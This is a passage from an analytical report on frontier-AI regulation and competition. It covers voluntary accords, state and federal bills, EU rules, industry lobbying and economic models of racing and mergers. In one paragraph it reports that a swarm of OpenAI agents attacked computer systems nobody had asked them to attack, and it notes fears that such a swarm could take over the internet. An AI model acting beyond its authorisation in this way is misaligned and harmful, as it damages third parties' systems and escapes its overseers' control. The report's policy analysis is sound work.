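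If both firms break the promise, they share the blame, and the embarrassment may reduce each one's payoff by only 1. Launching together is then worth 5 to each, more than the 3 a firm gets if it waits while its rival launches. The promise has made mutual restraint possible but not certain. With these figures, a firm should wait only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will wait too.

Safety commitments are harder to sustain when more firms sign them. Suppose a firm has five rivals instead of one, and a single early launch is enough to ruin the benefit of waiting. If each rival has an independent 85% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all five do is about 44%, so the firm launches, even though it may consider each rival trustworthy.

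Outside auditors could help by making it easier to see who has kept the promise. If they raised each firm's confidence in each rival from 85% to 95%, the chance that all five would keep the promise would rise to 77%, above the 50% needed. An auditor that reported only to the company it audited would not raise rivals' confidence, so the minimum standards due in January may matter more than the deadline for hiring auditors.

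Joint promises have a mixed record. METR found that some companies had agreed to the Seoul commitments but published no safety framework, and Google published its full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. If companies miss deadlines for publishing documents, a joint promise is unlikely to be enough to make them delay a model, which is far harder.

The Accord asks for things that outsiders can check, such as whether a company has an external auditor on 31 December. Nobody can easily verify that a company would pause if its models became too dangerous. Forming a safety team also puts no signatory at a disadvantage to the others, because they all do it at the same time. Competition is therefore least likely to break promises of this kind. But the Accord does not commit any of the six companies to stop if its safeguards aren't ready, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023.

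## What have incumbents lobbied for, and what did it change?

A law can bind firms that would never sign a voluntary accord, so AI companies have worked hard to influence such laws. In the United States, these laws have mostly required companies to disclose information. Between 2024 and 2026, states required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report accidents, but lawmakers and governors rejected the main provisions that would have stopped a dangerous release.

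### California's first attempt

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut their models down and pay for an outside audit every year. It would also have barred them from releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

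Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it. It wanted him to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models, and to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. In August legislators dropped the agency and limited most fines to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. They also changed the standard developers had to meet from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care". Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that he wasn't certain.

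OpenAI opposed even the amended bill. It argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then a newcomer, said California should probably pass it.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and so could miss a small but dangerous model. The veto gave OpenAI, Google and Meta what they wanted, but their lobbying may not have caused it, since members of Congress, investors and academics had also urged him to reject the bill. Anthropic's influence on the August amendments is easier to trace, because Wiener credited the company when he announced them, but the amendments never became law.

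### How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice, and in 2025 they mainly emphasized transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, took the same approach, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after vetoing the earlier one.

SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train very large models. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious accidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers. An earlier version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final vote.

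In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Legislators granted much less, allowing the state to accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own only for accident reporting. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September, and Meta called it a positive step after Newsom signed it.

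Amodei says Anthropic began with transparency because it feared that detailed rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the most serious risks. The company expected disclosure to reveal which risks were real, so that legislators could then write narrower rules. He says Anthropic helped pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, SB 315. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and the approach also suited a company that already published most of what these laws require.

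SB 53 turned the voluntary practice of publishing a safety framework into a legal duty, including for firms that had made no safety commitments. But each company still writes its own framework and can weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California can penalize a developer for breaking its current promises, but cannot require it to keep promises it has withdrawn. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, but it did not prevent the withdrawal.

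New York's RAISE Act was similarly softened after legislators passed it. The version they approved in June 2025, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it or bring it closer to California's law. She signed it in December after the sponsors agreed to remove the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

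| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish a safety framework or protocol** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Hold back an unreasonably dangerous model** | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Maximum fine** | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

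New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. It gives developers less time to report most incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version while asking for a federal law. A $1 million fine is only 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, so embarrassment probably matters more than the fine.

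Massachusetts state senators have revived a requirement that California dropped. Their proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. It divided the industry, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Europe's code and its delays

The European Union went further than California with its AI Act of 2024, which it passed before most companies had a framework that lawmakers could copy. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. This duty took effect in August 2025, and a code of practice published that July explains how to comply. Companies may choose whether to sign the code, but the Act binds them either way.

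Under the code's safety chapter, a developer must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. This is closer to Anthropic's old promise to pause than anything in SB 53 is, although the developer still writes the criteria. The European Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the Act's rules on these models. The maximum fine would be $300 million for the company with $10 billion in revenue.

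OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Google signed despite warning that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts, especially those on copyright, would harm innovation.

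Meta's refusal is weak evidence of how it would have reacted to safety rules alone, because the code also covers transparency and copyright. xAI's partial signature is more informative, because the company accepted the chapter that might require it to hold back a model but rejected the one that mostly requires documentation.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone important parts of its AI Act by two years. They wanted the delay to cover both general-purpose models and high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. The EU later postponed the rules for most high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028. But it left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI.

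### Overriding the states

As states passed AI laws, companies asked for a federal override, a national law or order that displaces those laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed exempting developers from state rules in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. Google also asked for a single national approach to frontier models.

The case for one set of rules is reasonable. If ten states each required their own $20 million annual audit, a developer would pay $200 million a year, and the tenth audit would probably find little that the first nine had missed. Congress could solve this by making every state accept the same audit. If it instead overrode the state laws without requiring a federal audit, the developer would save another $20 million a year, but no law would require its models to be audited.

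Congress first tried to override state AI laws in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of them for ten years, without adding federal safety rules. Amodei opposed this publicly, and that July the Senate removed a revised version by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state's law, so SB 53 took effect as planned.

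In their June 2026 discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan offered the states' critics a three-year override of state laws in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

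Companies were lobbying the congressional aides who would work on such bills. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that a dozen aides flew to Austin, Texas, at the industry's expense and met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to override state rules. The same week, Anthropic instead asked Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*.

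In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with a narrower override and stronger auditing rules. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. California's law uses the same figures, so a state law that Congress might have displaced had already shaped the federal text.

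Supporters of an override still saw it as a way to reduce duplication. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". But Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

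The override campaign has so far failed to displace the main state safety laws. It may still have discouraged legislators from passing stricter ones, but that effect would be hard to detect.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally with his wife. Meta committed about $65 million to separate groups that focused on state elections.

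Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). It paid half of this in late July. Groups opposing strict rules have nearly five times as much as Anthropic donated, though Public First Action could also raise money from other donors.

The most direct contest was over Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Earle reports that Public First Action gave $3 million to a group supporting him, as part of a $10 million effort by groups linked to Anthropic. Leading the Future attacked him, and he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. Candidates lose primaries for many reasons, and Bores also had well-funded supporters, but legislators elsewhere may still have concluded that sponsoring a safety law could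 end their careers.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November general election. That month, the AI newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and those favouring safety had done well. It said AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It still considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although President Trump would have to sign it.

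A campaign group's record of wins is weak evidence of its influence, because it can back candidates who were going to win anyway. As of September, Public First Action had spent little of its money, and one of its few disclosed purchases was about $100,000 of advertising for an Illinois congresswoman. Any credit it deserves for the November results therefore depends on what it did in the last few weeks before the election.

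### The call for pacing

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Employees of frontier developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei used the letter's phrase in an essay that called on the whole industry to slow down.

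Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. The second is the Hugging Face hack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

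He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Some of this would need the government's help because of antitrust law.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies.

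*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Musk, whose AI business was by then part of SpaceX, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He also said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the essay pointed in the right direction but that "the details need working through".

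These statements differ in how much the speakers gave up or committed to. Anthropic promised to let evaluators in. Altman gave safety as his reason for postponing a share sale. Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay without making an equally specific commitment. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear whether the companies even agreed on what "slow" meant.

The government was unconvinced. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said otherwise people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". His test is fair to a firm that could slow down alone with little harm to itself, but less fair to one in a close race, which could lose by slowing down first.

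Amodei's plan may also gain less time than he wants. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, but he also says democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If Doctorow is right that Chinese open-weight models are only four months behind, the democracies could gain about four months. To gain even a year, Amodei would need either an agreement with China or a longer lead.

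This helps to explain why Amodei combines pacing with tighter controls on exports of AI chips. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip-export bills that he supports. Keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers would give American developers more time for safety work, and would also protect them from some of their cheapest competitors. The controls fit both Amodei's stated concern and his company's commercial interest, so we can't tell from his support which matters more to him.

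### What the companies did in Washington

The essay created an opportunity for legislation. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. Four days after the essay appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for compulsory independent audits and mandatory safety standards set by the government, not by AI companies. They also asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

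The companies asked for relief from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. The administration rejected the request, and at the end of September the companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. Meanwhile, Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill among lawmakers. Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October, and many safety advocates were dismayed.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both would make developers hire outside evaluators, but under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available".

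The draft would also have made it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to block it, and the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the draft contained no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

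Suppose the department thinks a model has a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, and blocking it would cost the developer and its customers $1 billion. The expected harm from release is $2 billion, so blocking is worthwhile. But if the court counts only the $1 billion, it will allow the release. Under the draft, the judge was supposed to weigh only the costs of blocking, though a judge might well consider the danger anyway, since the department would have to explain it.

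Anthropic's draft, like the FRONTIER Act at the time, would have overridden the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft went further by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. But Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including good provisions on security and on AI that escapes its developer's control.

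Anthropic had a particular reason to distrust officials. In June 2026, a presidential order stated that it did not create any compulsory licensing of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed the public's access to them, according to the Center for American Progress. A company would naturally want a judge to review the next such decision after that experience. Judicial review can protect a developer from an official with a grudge, but it can also delay a decision that is right.

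After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the override wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Stanciuc (2026) also reports the planned revision in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. This is some evidence that a safety norm still influenced Anthropic, because the company agreed to revise the wording after criticism from people who had expected better of it.

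On 30 November Amodei took a stronger position, offering five principles for legislation as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The principles range from risk assessments to pacing. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' existing liability for harm.

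The essay is hard to reconcile with the draft that leaked six weeks earlier. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or the draft may never have reflected Amodei's own views. But the election had also changed what Congress was likely to pass, and an override had become less realistic. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

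### The three bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although Congress had been discussing doing so in June.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding bill and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had helped lead the original bill but had not formally joined the new one. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent organizations to check the models.

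The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. The bill's sponsors, the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

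Companies had had only days to respond to the MONITOR Act and the full text of the SAFE AI Act, so their earlier positions are the best guide to what they might accept. Amodei's principles come closest to the SAFE AI Act, because both include embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of progress. They may differ on liability, because Amodei wants a company to pay when it has failed to take reasonable care, while the bill might make even a careful developer pay for an AI agent's unexpected attack.

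The MONITOR Act would be a harder test for Anthropic because it would require developers to obtain approval before releasing a model, whereas Anthropic's October draft required the government to go to court before it could stop a release. If approval took three months, the government would lose nothing from the delay, while the developer would lose a quarter's sales.

OpenAI's position is less definite. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December Altman and Brockman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". OpenAI could hold that view and support any of the three bills, or oppose them all in favour of a weaker one. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay, which included common standards and limits on progress, but this doesn't commit Google or SpaceX to a particular bill. Nvidia, which sells chips to most developers, was among the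 companies that had lobbied for an override of state laws, but none of the three bills would override stronger ones.

### Do leaders want rules and followers resist them?

If safety rules mainly protect whoever is ahead, we would expect leading firms to support them and trailing firms to oppose them. The table gives each firm's competitive position at the time, because several have since changed places.

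| Firm | Market position at the time | Measure | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Leader in chatbots, 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Google | Behind OpenAI in chatbots, 2024 | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Challenger, 2024 | SB 1047 | Cautiously favourable after amendments |
| xAI | New challenger, 2024 | SB 1047 | Musk supported it |
| Anthropic | Challenger in chatbots, 2025 | SB 53 | Supported |
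| OpenAI | Leader in chatbots, 2025 | SB 53 | Asked for other rules to count instead |
| OpenAI and Google | Among the leaders, 2025 | EU code | Signed |
| Meta | Behind the leading models, 2025 | EU code | Refused |
| xAI | Challenger, 2025 | EU code | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Mistral | Well behind the leaders, 2025 | EU code | Signed, but asked for parts of the AI Act to be delayed |
| Anthropic | Among the leaders, September 2026 | Pacing | Proposed it |
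| SpaceX (formerly xAI) | Challenger, September 2026 | Pacing | Musk endorsed it |
| Anthropic | Among the leaders, October 2026 | Government power to block models | Accepted it only through a court |

There is only weak evidence that leading AI companies support regulation and challengers oppose it. In 2024 the leader in chatbots opposed SB 1047, while two challengers ended up more or less in favour. The EU code fits the pattern better, since the leaders signed and Meta refused, but Mistral signed too. Musk supported both SB 1047 and a slowdown in AI development while his company was behind. His support for a slowdown could be self-interested, because it might help his company catch up with the leaders, but self-interest can explain support from a company in any position in the race.

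A company's identity predicts its stance on safety rules better than whether it is ahead. Anthropic favoured frontier safety rules as a small challenger and continued to do so as a leader, while Meta and OpenAI more often asked for lighter or more uniform rules. However, one change at Anthropic fits the theory of regulatory capture. When it had the most to lose from a blocked release, it drafted a bill that would have made releases difficult to block.

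There is stronger evidence that firms accept disclosure more readily than liability or government control over releases. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which included all three. None of them fought SB 53 nearly as hard after Wiener rebuilt it around disclosure. The final RAISE Act kept its reporting duties but lost its ban on dangerous releases. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for a disaster if they published safety reports and had not caused it intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill.

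An honest firm that doubted regulators' ability to judge its models would probably have this preference too, since publishing a document costs little, while a mistaken ban can keep a company's most important product off the market. The preference therefore doesn't show that firms care more about profit than safety. It does predict which provisions their lobbying will remove, and the provisions dropped in California and New York were those that could have stopped a launch.

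Several cases don't fit this pattern. Anthropic was prepared to accept the duty in SB 1047 to hold back dangerous models, and Amodei now argues that obeying a safety law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. Signatories of the EU code agreed not to go ahead with any model that fails their own tests. In Massachusetts, Google and OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic over independent evaluators, so firms that accept a duty to publish can still disagree about a duty to be examined.

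## Do mergers and fewer rivals make AI development safer?

The laws passed so far rarely stop a dangerous launch, and a company that holds back alone may lose business. If rivalry makes developers hurry, fewer rivals might slow them down. Two economic models from 2026 support this idea, but their assumptions are questionable. The deals companies have made offer little support for it, because most moved people and money to firms that were already racing.

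### Dividing money between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety work lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe but delays the AGI's arrival.

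When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put a larger share of it into speed and a smaller share into safety. Suppose the industry has 120 units to spend. Two firms with 60 each might put half into safety, for a total of 60. Six firms with 20 each might feel able to spare only a fifth, for a total of 24. With six firms, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to go wrong.

The model also has a critical market size. Below this number of firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving it. This can be rational if a firm can't stop its rival, because it may expect to lose even more if the rival builds AGI. Suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to its rival, and that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. The firm that builds AGI then expects to lose 20,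 while its rival expects to lose 80.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls similar conditions the "suicide region". It argues that well-designed liability could deter firms from deploying AGI that nobody has certified as safe, even when the danger is existential.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. When the number is below the critical size, firms can afford more safety work, and the AGI they build is less likely to be catastrophic. Above that size, the extra resources make catastrophe more likely. Dziuda therefore told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

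That advice is hard to apply without knowing which side of the cutoff the industry is on. In March 2026 a White House official counted at least five frontier developers and called this a blessing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Having fewer firms also isn't always better in the model. A cautious, publicly funded developer could improve matters by joining the race, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful.

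### What a month's delay must achieve

The economist Li Gan derives a more exact condition in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Using more gets the firm through the period sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up, and a catastrophe at any firm ruins all of them.

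The condition uses five quantities:

- N is the number of firms.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its final payoff that a firm loses by waiting a month.
- κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month's lead multiplies a firm's odds of beating a rival to the commercial prize by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The firms divide the rest equally, whoever wins.
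- V is the amount by which a month's delay cuts the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the risks of catastrophe over the whole period.

A firm that delays by a month loses r because its payoff comes later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N, because its rivals become likelier to win the prize. In return it makes everyone safer, but only one Nth of the danger comes from its own systems, so its delay removes only V/N. It accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition:

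V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three firms, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3%, so a firm slows down only if a month's delay cuts the hazard by at least that much.

To put the second term in money, suppose the prize is worth 300 and each firm also keeps 100 whoever wins. A firm level with its two rivals has a one-in-three chance of the prize, so it expects 200. A month's lead raises that chance by about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 5, or 2.5% of 200. Discounting brings the value of a month to 2.75%. Since the firm removes only a third of the hazard by delaying, a month's delay has to be three times as useful before the firm will accept it.

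If the catastrophe risk is 75%, a cut of this size would lower it to about 73%. A rule that delayed all three firms together would be worth adopting for a much smaller cut. The rule wouldn't change any firm's odds of winning, and the industry would take the whole hazard into account, so V would only have to exceed r, which is 0.25%.

| | Cut in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe risk |
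|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three firms racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four firms racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three firms under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the model, going from three firms to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, about a third of the reduction from a common rule. If one of the three firms alone adopted the common rule's research limit, its rivals would cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule's. The voluntary White House Accord wouldn't slow the race in this model, since it leaves each firm free to choose its speed.

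Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, a credible commitment to move cautiously leads competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends partly on the number of firms, N. Rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down themselves only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each firm keeps anyway. That multiple is 0 for two firms, 3 for three and 8 for four. In the example the prize is three times what each firm keeps, so the rival would slow down if there were two firms, rivals would hardly react if there were three, and they would have a reason to speed up if there were four. This may be the best argument for having few developers, since rivals are then more likely to match one firm's caution.

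### How far the numbers can be trusted

The risks in the table are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that three racing firms would spend half their computing power on research. He then chose the value of κ that produces this result. If a head start mattered half as much, three firms would create a risk of 49%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, a common rule would lower it by 21 percentage points, not 69.

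Much also depends on the danger each firm adds. The table assumes that, at any given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many firms there are, so each of four firms carries a quarter of it. But a fourth developer might be as dangerous as each of the first three. In that case, the cut in hazard a firm requires before it will wait is 7.5% with two firms, 8.3% with three and 8.0% with four, so firms are slightly more willing to wait with four than with three. Total risk still rises with each added firm in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five firms, because a catastrophe could start at one more firm.

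Neither version describes a merger very well. When Gan removes a firm, its computing power disappears too, as if the firm had gone bankrupt and nobody had bought its chips. In a real merger, the buyer keeps the chips and the researchers, so it has more resources. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources make AGI safer only if few enough firms remain.

These gains are also possible without losing a competitor. If all three firms spent 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall to about 54%, almost the same as with two firms, even though they would use some of the added safety to race faster. If every firm published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan doubts that real openness would work so well, because firms would publish late, keep some research private and help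 foreign rivals.

### What six deals did

Applying the models to a real deal requires knowing whether a frontier developer stopped competing and where its people and money went.

| Deal | What the buyer got | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Two founders, most of the staff and a licence, for about $650 million | Inflection left the frontier, and its leaders joined a richer firm |
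| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | The chief executive, part of the team and a licence | A small developer's talent moved to a larger one |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Two founders, some researchers and a licence, for about $2.7 billion | Character.AI gave up training its own large models, and Google gained a leader for Gemini |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | A 49% stake for about $14.3 billion, and the chief executive | No developer left, but a supplier came partly under one customer's ownership |
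| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | The chief executive, some engineers and a licence, for about $2.4 billion | No frontier developer left, and Google gained staff |
| SpaceX and xAI, February 2026 | The whole company | The number of rivals stayed the same, and xAI gained a richer parent |

Inflection is the closest match to the case in the models. It had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was training AI systems meant to compete with OpenAI's. After the deal it stopped trying to build the most capable systems and turned to selling AI to businesses. But Mustafa Suleyman, its former chief executive, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and in late 2025 he set up a team there to pursue superintelligence. Microsoft had until then relied mostly on OpenAI's models, so the deal helped create a new competitor in Inflection's place.

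In 2024 Google paid Character.AI in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, who had left Google in 2021 after it cautiously declined to release a chatbot he had helped build. He became one of the leaders of Gemini. Character.AI mainly made companion chatbots, so its retreat from training large models did little to reduce competition among frontier developers. Adept was smaller still, and its former chief executive went on to lead a new Amazon lab that built AI agents.

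Scale AI supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and other developers. OpenAI and Google began moving their business elsewhere once Meta owned nearly half of Scale, so the deal may have raised rivals' costs for a while. Scale also tested AI models, and the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen it as an outside evaluator earlier in 2025. Developers have good reason to hesitate before showing an unreleased model to an evaluator partly owned by a competitor.

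Windsurf made a tool for writing software. OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion, but the agreement lapsed and Google hired Windsurf's leaders. Another start-up, Cognition, then bought the rest of the company. The companies were competing for Windsurf's engineers, and whichever company got them was going to use them to speed up its own development.

SpaceX and xAI both belonged to Elon Musk's group of companies, and their merger left the number of frontier developers unchanged. It gave xAI access to more capital and, potentially, a larger prize to pursue. *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, an essay by abundanist, reports that SpaceX's stock market filing puts its potential market at $28.5 trillion, roughly 80% of it in business applications, though the essay considers such hopes illusory. A firm that believes in a prize of that size has more reason to hurry. In Gan's model, when the prize's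 share of the industry's value rises from 50% to 75%, three firms race as hard as they can and the risk reaches 81%.

On paper, several of these deals brought staff under more safety promises. Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all signed voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, while Adept and Character.AI had signed neither. Inflection signed both, the second two months after most of its staff had left, but it isn't among the twelve companies METR counted as having safety frameworks. This probably mattered little, because Inflection no longer trained frontier models. xAI already had a framework before the merger, and SpaceX later signed the White House Accord.

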